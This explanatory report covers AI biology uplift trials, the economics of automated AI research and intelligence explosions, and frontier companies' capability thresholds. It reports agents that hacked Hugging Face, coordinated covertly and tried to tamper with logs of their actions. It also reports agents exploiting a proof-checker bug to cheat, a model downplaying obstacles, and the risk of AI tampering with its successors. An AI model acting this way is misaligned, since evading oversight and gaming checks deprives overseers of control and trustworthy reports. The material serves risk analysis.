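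An experienced virologist might have got more from the same models. Virologists wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, so each one already describes the right details in the right vocabulary. A beginner may not know which details matter and is less likely to notice a wrong answer. SecureBio replies that the same models can teach people the basics until they reach the sort of problem the test covers. This is reasonable, but the trial gave people eight weeks and a free choice of models, and very few finished.

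The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had all the equipment and materials they needed, didn't have to hide what they were doing, and worked on separate tasks that they never had to combine into one project. They also worked with a virus that is simpler to build than many dangerous ones. The trial was harder in other ways, since a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks and could study in the evenings or ask a friend for help. These differences make it hard to know whether the trial overstates or understates the danger, even for the models of 2025.

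### The forecasters' mistake

The trial's result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

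| Forecasters | Internet alone | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists were the least accurate, which is odd because they know best how hard the work is. Perhaps they have done it for so long that they have forgotten what it was like to be a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so it may also have been chance.

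Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that, in 2028, people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a later trial were to find that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

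If the trial showed a fivefold advantage for novices, the forecasters would raise their estimate of the risk, but by much less than fivefold. This makes sense if many of the most likely causes are accidents or people who already have training.

### Trained scientists

Trained scientists will probably benefit from AI before novices do. In 2025 SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part in its test whether a model that did well on it would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not yet use such models in their work.

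Anthropic has since run several exercises with trained biologists. In one, they planned a demanding virology project on paper, either with AI or with the internet alone. Those who used Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those without AI. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that plans made with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete plan with either model.

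In another exercise, teams that each paired a biologist with an expert in using AI had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams did slightly better overall, but the judges couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the specialists' teams, and the best of the other teams beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without AI, though no team tried it that way.

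If general biologists can do a specialist's work, more people could contribute to a weapons programme or a vaccine. But the specialists still noticed problems the AI had missed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tended to offer optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until somebody challenged it. Some of its numbers were guesses, and a few were wrong by a factor of ten. People who knew the subject caught these errors more often, while others kept them in their work.

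Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it would help, meaning that it saved an expert a meaningful amount of time. A score of 4 would mean insights that matched those of a world-leading expert, and no expert has yet given that score to any of Anthropic's models. SecureBio's scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol also gave experts meaningful help but still needed a person's judgement.

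None of these exercises took place in a laboratory, and nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with trained scientists. METR, an AI testing organisation, had a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial. It points out that a trial with trained scientists would be harder to recruit for, and also harder to judge because it is less clear what counts as success in new research than in a standard task.

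### Overstated, delayed or aimed at the wrong people?

The Active Site trial supports the view that the concern is overstated. In 2025, models that outscored most virologists on a difficult test did not detectably help beginners complete the laboratory work. AI Frontiers' argument about hundreds of millions of new virologists therefore looks much weaker, because most of those people would still fail in the laboratory. The article also accepted that no freely available model could create and release a deadly virus for a user without expertise.

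Others think the danger is only delayed, because AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025 and people are getting used to working with them. This is plausible, but higher test scores are weak evidence for it. If a score of about 44% didn't translate into laboratory success, there is no particular reason to think 59% will. The forecasters expected slow progress, predicting that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. But they had been badly wrong about the first trial and may have overcorrected.

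A delay would also end sooner if people no longer had to do the practical work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) concludes that AI is removing the mental barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It notes that a novice who could design an experiment might leave the laboratory work to trained staff or machines, and that nobody has tested this. The novice's lack of laboratory skill would then matter much less, but other people might notice what the experiment was for.

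The view that experts matter more than novices fits the evidence best. AI now seems to save trained biologists time and help them work outside their specialties, both of which a capable group would want. Anthropic judged in 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking to do harm. However, there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and the evidence that AI helps them comes mostly from plans and ratings. Similar evidence made AI look very useful to novices, but it proved less useful when they were tested in a laboratory.

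A new trial could settle some of this, and the main obstacle is time rather than money. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for one widely used set of biology questions. But a team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR therefore suggests running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests of each new model. Until someone does that, the best laboratory evidence will be about models more than a year out of date.

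## Why is AI research a domain of concern?

AI research is a domain of concern because an AI that could do it by itself could build a better AI, which could build a better one still, and the series might end in superintelligence. Along the way, it would probably also produce AIs that are excellent at hacking and virology. The danger is indirect, since a better way of training AI can't itself shut down a power grid or make anybody ill.

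The likely users of an automated AI researcher are also different. They are AI companies, several of which are trying to build one, and governments that fear a rival will build one first. A terrorist would have little use for one because it needs a great many expensive chips to make progress.

### What could go wrong?

Very fast progress would bring the benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines, sooner, but it would also bring the dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. This is the main concern of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also worry that people who do less of the research will understand less of it and become worse at noticing when something has gone wrong. An AI with bad aims could then pass those aims on by tampering with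 its successors.

Large numbers of agents are already hard to supervise. When OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents were supposed to be taking hacking tests separately. Chan and colleagues report that the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They weren't doing AI research, but a company that automated its research would have to supervise far more agents.

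Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic, and consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start a fully automated research programme at top speed with today's safeguards. Those safeguards are unreliable even for current AI. Nobody can safely rehearse the later stages the way a car company crashes cars to find out what goes wrong, and people may get only one chance with an AI they can't control.

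Success could also be dangerous, because whoever controlled the process might pull far ahead of everyone else. If the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-month lead soon amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A rival could narrow the gap by automating its own research or stealing the leader's work. It might also attack the leader's data centres before the gap widened.

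### From Turing to the intelligence recursion

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that a machine with human abilities "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In 1965 Good argued that this could happen through machines designing their own successors, and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s.

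Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong. Suppose one machine designs another that is 10% better, but the next design adds only 5% of the original machine's ability, the one after that 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. The machines will keep improving forever without ever becoming more than 20% better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also argue that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find.

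Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research and development done entirely by AI. They imagine a large population of AIs designing the next generation together, whereas "self-improvement" suggests one AI editing its own code. A recursion becomes an intelligence explosion only if progress keeps accelerating and quickly outpaces people. Today's AI-assisted research is neither, since people still direct it.

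"Explosion" has more than one meaning. Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances happening within months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for abilities that become infinite in a finite time, which is physically impossible. Someone could therefore expect the first kind of explosion and rule out the second.

Genewein and colleagues say AI can improve its successors through better designs, better data and better teamwork, which they compare with human genes, culture and division of labour. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, with no change to its basic design. People improved mostly through culture and teamwork because they couldn't rewrite their genes, but an AI that does AI research could also improve its successors' designs.

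### A million researchers and a tenfold speed-up

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed. A company running 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of about a million researchers.

That number is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for uncertainty. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models do.

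Yet Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument on only a tenfold speed-up, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. They don't explain how a million researchers would produce that figure. The speed-up could be so much smaller than the number of researchers because they duplicate one another's work, share a limited supply of chips for experiments, and sometimes have to wait for others to finish.

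Suppose the company previously had 1,000 human researchers, so its workforce grows a thousandfold. If people spent 10% of their time waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up, research could never go more than ten times as fast, no matter how quickly everybody thought. Researchers duplicating each other's work could limit the gain by a similar amount. If the pace of research rose with the cube root of the number of researchers, a thousandfold increase in researchers would also make it ten times as fast.

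The relationship between research labour and the pace of AI progress is disputed. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an effect roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. If each further doubling took the same multiple, a thousandfold increase in research labour would make progress nearly four times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and about 20 times as fast by Redwood's. The tenfold assumption lies between these figures, but Redwood's estimate is for faster workers, and extra workers normally help less.

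### When does progress accelerate?

Economists have a simple model of whether progress speeds up or slows down. Let $S$ be the level of AI software, meaning how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let $R$ be the amount of research effort. The proportional growth rate of $S$ is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=c\,R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

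While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $R$ is proportional to $S$. The growth rate of $S$ is then proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$, and each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5, doubling the workforce makes research 1.52 times as fast, but the remaining ideas are harder, which slows it by a factor of 1.41. The extra researchers slightly more than make up for this, so progress accelerates. If $\lambda$ is only 0.4, doubling the workforce makes research 1.32 times as fast, which isn't enough to make up for the harder ideas, so progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

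| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| 11th doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Time for 10 doublings | 7.5 years | 14 years |
| Time for 20 doublings | 11 years | 42 years |

A small difference in $\lambda$ therefore has an enormous effect in the long run but little effect at the start. Real progress is irregular, so an observer who saw the second doubling take 11 months instead of 13 couldn't be confident about which path the company was on.

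With $\lambda$ at 0.6, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. Chan and colleagues treat such a result as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction, according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which studies a version of the model with randomly timed discoveries.

### What values do the real numbers take?

Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied past progress in three areas of AI research. Their estimates average 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

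These estimates are very uncertain. Progress accelerates if $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, and the central estimates for the three areas are between 1.2 and 1.9. But in two of the areas the plausible range extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38.

A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Economists usually assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Companies were also buying far more chips over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimates too high. Leaving out other factors, such as improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, could make them too low.

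The model also leaves out the generation time, which is how long it takes to build each generation of AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and if that never changed, there could be at most four generations a year. Progress could still be extremely fast, since each generation might improve on the last by a larger factor. Ord also points out that these models mostly describe AI becoming cheaper to run rather than cleverer. The difference matters because a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one outstanding researcher would.

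### Frictions on the way to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow the transition from AGI to superintelligence, with possible ways round each of them.

| Friction | Why it could slow progress | What could overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep up | Profits from AI, and more efficient AI |
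| Neural networks | The current approach may be unable to reach AGI | New approaches, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | More and better AI researchers |
| Human concepts | An AI trained on human ideas may be unable to form new ones | Large groups of AIs, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | It becomes hard to tell whether a superhuman AI has improved | Tests that AI creates, and AI help for human judges |
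| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | Competition between companies and between states |

The problem of human concepts is the most speculative. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on what people knew before Newton could work out general relativity. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 are some evidence that it can go beyond its training data, but physics also needs experiments, which take time.

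Evaluation could be a serious obstacle to automated research, which depends on knowing which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A similar bug in a research programme could lead it to report rapid progress that hadn't happened.

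Public opposition is already slowing data centre construction in the United States, where developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance. Slower construction matters less for an intelligence explosion that needs only better software, since that could happen on chips a company already owns.

### Would harder ideas or scarce chips stop an explosion?

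Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad's view that it is a strong assumption that growth will keep accelerating in this way. In most fields, ideas get harder to find. For example, sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

Genewein and colleagues reply that an 18-fold increase is easy when the researchers are software. They estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply the available computing power by about ten each year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after 15 months. Without the extra spending, the factor is about four a year and the increase takes about two years. The chip industry took half a century, but if AI progresses much faster than chips did, it will also use up the easy ideas faster.

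Scarce computing power may be a bigger obstacle to an intelligence explosion than scarce ideas, because AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and the rest for the final training of its models. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips, but their results were inconclusive. Their analysis suggests that better software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. The obstacle is much weaker if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models.

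Past progress in software may also have depended on larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If algorithms mainly help when there is more computing power to use them on, progress could stall once a company stopped buying chips. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for algorithms suited to huge models because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers who expected no more chips might look for and find different algorithms.

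An explosion could also stop early because AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from steps that AI can make more efficient and half from steps that it can't. Even if AI made the first half free, training would cost half as much as before and then get no cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it reaches a part that AI can't improve.

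This evidence doesn't rule out an explosion, but it gives more reason to expect large, temporary accelerations than endless ones. Even a temporary acceleration could take AI from human level to far beyond it.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

AI companies now use AI in most of their work. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

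Some tests compare AI directly with human researchers. Anthropic tested how well AI chooses the next step in a research project. Its 2025 models beat people 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Models also tend to beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program or training method more efficient. They are much worse at complicated debugging. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

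Other tests have become too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI has to reproduce the results of published research. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later. But reproducing a result is easier than discovering it, because the paper provides the method and the expected result.

METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they take a human expert. In 2023 the best systems could do tasks that took people seconds. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could do tasks that took at least 16 hours, about the longest METR could measure without creating new tasks. The length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months at first and, according to Chan and colleagues, has doubled about every three months since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found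 a smaller acceleration in the same data, 40% from October 2024, which would mean a doubling about every five months.

Predictions depend heavily on how quickly task length doubles. AI could do 16-hour tasks in April 2026. If that length doubled every seven months, AI could do tasks of about five working weeks by mid-2028. Doubling every five months would give about 15 weeks, and doubling every three months would give over three years. Chan and colleagues settle on an estimate of several months, which is long enough for many AI research projects. But the tasks in such tests have clear goals, whereas researchers often have to discover that their original goal was wrong.

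Epoch AI also found that its overall index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This isn't good evidence of a recursion, because AI was writing very little of the leading companies' code at the time. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason step by step.

### Does AI make researchers faster?

AI can write a high share of the code without making research much faster. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code that isn't worth much. Coding is also only part of the job. If it takes 40% of an engineer's week and AI makes it instantaneous, the engineer works only 1.7 times as fast.

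Direct evidence about speed is weak and partly out of date. In 2025 METR ran a controlled trial in which AI made experienced programmers slower. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated four times. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and spring 2026. These later figures suggest that AI has become more useful since the trial, but only the trial randomized the use of AI. Cunningham and colleagues would like another trial with better models.

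They use the fourfold estimate to check whether AI is already improving fast enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

- how much software progress comes from extra research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves, which they put at about 6.5

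The middle number therefore has to be at least 0.15, which means each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by only about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A 15% gain per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

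Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but isn't yet strong enough. The gap between 9% and 15% makes this conclusion look more secure than it is. If the first number were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%. However, the two studies measure research effort slightly differently, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. If it is, the gap would widen again.

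### A fast assistant or an autonomous researcher?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that the system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

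The main difference between a fast assistant and an autonomous researcher is that only the researcher would continue a laboratory's work without people. The assistant would finish its current tasks and then stop, because nobody would be there to choose the next question or notice that a promising result was a mistake. With an autonomous researcher, the laboratory's pace would depend on how many chips it had rather than how many people it employed.

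People limit how fast a laboratory can go even when they do very little of the work. If they have to do 5% of it at their usual speed, research can go at most 20 times as fast, and if they have to do 1%, the limit is 100 times. Anthropic's 26% is far below the 95% or 99% automation in these examples. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by only about 35%. Going from 95% to 100% would therefore speed up research much more than going from 21% to 26%.

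A company could test an AI's autonomy by giving it and a human team the same budget and several months to improve a real model. Cunningham and colleagues ask for this kind of data, which would compare what companies get for their money from AI, from people and from both together. The AI should also have to choose its own experiments, because deciding what to work on is one of the hardest parts of research.

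Even an AI that could do AI research on its own might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in areas where a computer can check the results, such as software and mathematics. An AI could become very good at improving AI for those areas without getting much better at diplomacy or running a school. It would be superhuman in several fields but would not meet most definitions of superintelligence, unless it also found a better way for AI to learn everything else.

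### When do experts expect it?

Forecasters have become bolder, but they are predicting different events. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked about a large acceleration in AI progress. Superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts 20%, that the growth of effective computing power (chips and software combined) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

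Both forecasts could be right. An AI might be able to build its successor, but no faster than people could. In that case, research would be fully automated without speeding up. The METR panel also answered before most of the rapid changes of 2026, and Clark's company is trying to build the systems he predicted.

Some forecasts now put superintelligence itself very close. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert level in most fields within ten years. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. That is the earliest date they consider possible, not the most likely one, and it depends on how they define superintelligence.

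Some of the people closest to the research want it to go more slowly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". According to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), Altman was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and expected to need limits on how fast and how far it could go.

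## At what level of ability do companies and governments act?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already contains a limit of the kind Altman expects to need. It requires the company to stop developing an AI that can fully automate AI research until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. This is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a company or government requires stronger safeguards.

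Most of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025) depend on how much an AI helps someone or speeds up research, and hardly any depend on whether it surpasses the best human. An AI could therefore cross nearly all of them long before it was a superintelligence.

### Biology

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two levels of ability that the company uses in every domain. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at the Critical level could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

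| Threshold | What the AI can do | For whom | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | People with a basic technical background | Filters, checks on trusted users, protection against theft |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace a world-leading specialist | A well-funded, trained team | At least the same protections, covering more uses |
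| OpenAI, High | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat | Novices with some technical background | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable a dangerous new threat, or do all the work itself | Experts, or nobody | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough to cause severe additional harm | Groups with low to medium resources | A written safety case before release, and stronger security |

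The "novices" in these policies have some technical training. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Most participants in Active Site's laboratory trial were undergraduates, so the trial tested roughly the kind of people the policies describe.

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. An AI meets it if it can stand in for a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred leaders in the field. Few other thresholds mention the best humans, and even this one doesn't require the AI to surpass them.

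Anthropic and OpenAI also fix a date for the comparison. Anthropic's baseline is what the team could do with the best AI of 2023, and OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a company could release a series of models, each only slightly more helpful than the last, and never cross the threshold.

### Hacking

| Threshold | What the AI can do | For whom | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
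| Anthropic | No separate threshold | – | – |
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Anyone | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Nobody; the AI works alone | Safeguards during development too |
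| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm | Attackers in general | A written safety case before release, and stronger security |

OpenAI's hacking thresholds are based on what the AI does rather than whom it helps. A model could therefore be found to reach the Critical level without a trial on novices, which makes the threshold easier to test than those for biology.

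Hacking ability alone wouldn't put a model over any of Anthropic's thresholds, even if it made the model Critical under OpenAI's policy. The model might cross a threshold for misaligned AI, which applies when people rely heavily on an AI that has access to sensitive systems and some ability to act independently and deceive people. That threshold depends partly on how people use the AI, so the same model could be above it at one company and below it at another.

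### AI research

| Threshold | What the AI can do | Comparison | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | A whole company's researchers, or the earlier pace | Monitoring of all important AI development, security projects, outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
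| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time, for several months | Human scientists, or the pace of 2024 | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Substantially speed up AI progress | Historical rates | Stronger security and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | A team of researchers | Still stronger security |

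Most of these thresholds concern the pace of research or the work of whole teams. OpenAI's "superhuman research scientist" refers most clearly to surpassing people, but a model could reach its Critical level by speeding up research instead.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, better algorithms and extra chips each normally triple the effective computing power behind AI every year, so together they multiply it by nine. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, so computing power would be multiplied by 9², or 81, in a year. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, it would be multiplied by 9⁵, or about 59,000.

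OpenAI's threshold requires that pace to last only "several months". If that means six months, the company would have made two and a half years' worth of progress before it crossed the threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this is too late and that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation precisely enough for anyone to measure the speed-up. It proposes stopping when AI can complete tasks that take a person two months, as measured by METR at a 50% success rate. An independent body would do the evaluation.

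Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, four to five doublings beyond the 16-hour tasks that AI could do in April 2026. If that length doubles every three to five months, AI would reach the proposed limit between mid-2027 and early 2028, and METR would need new tests to measure it.

Anthropic has also struggled to define its threshold. In July 2026 it specified that AI progress as a whole must speed up for a model to cross it. If AI doubled the pace of research while something else, such as a shortage of chips, halved it, the overall pace would be unchanged and the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue steadily instead of accelerating. This makes sense for detecting an intelligence explosion, but a company could depend on AI for half its progress without its model crossing the threshold.

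OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* placed the models it covered below High, the lower of OpenAI's thresholds, for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released that reached High. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

### Proof or precaution?

Test scores alone aren't enough to determine whether a model has crossed these thresholds, because someone has to decide what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. A company can wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold before acting, or it can act whenever it can't confidently rule that out.

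The second policy makes sense if missing a dangerous model would be much worse than restricting a harmless one. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, $M$ the cost of missing it and $F$ the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Acting is better on average when

$$pM>(1-p)F,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act as soon as $p$ exceeds 1%. Companies don't publish $p$, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that says "we cannot rule it out" puts $p$ at 2% or 60%.

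The first important test of this approach was in biology. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release only models that were far enough below the thresholds or had stronger protections, known as ASL-3. Its earlier models were far enough below, but Anthropic was not sure that Claude Opus 4 was. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

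The protections included filters that block dangerous requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, and it tightened its security against theft of the model.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High for biology, and then did the same with GPT-5. In an explanation reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", but chose a precautionary approach.

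Neither company had the results of Active Site's trial when it made its decision. In that trial, AI did not detectably help beginners finish the laboratory work, so novices may have been less dangerous than the plans on paper suggested. But the safeguards were a small burden compared with a pandemic, so the precaution was reasonable even if it proves unnecessary.

Ruling out an ability gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. It therefore began publishing reports on sabotage risk for its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind instead uses early-warning tests with an alert level below the threshold, to give it time to prepare.

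### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical for hacking. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. It had also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

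OpenAI used automated tests and then human experts to determine whether Astra was Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on one public test. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that developers had disclosed more recently. Experts also watched the model work on well-protected software, where it found previously unknown flaws. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model with new safeguards.

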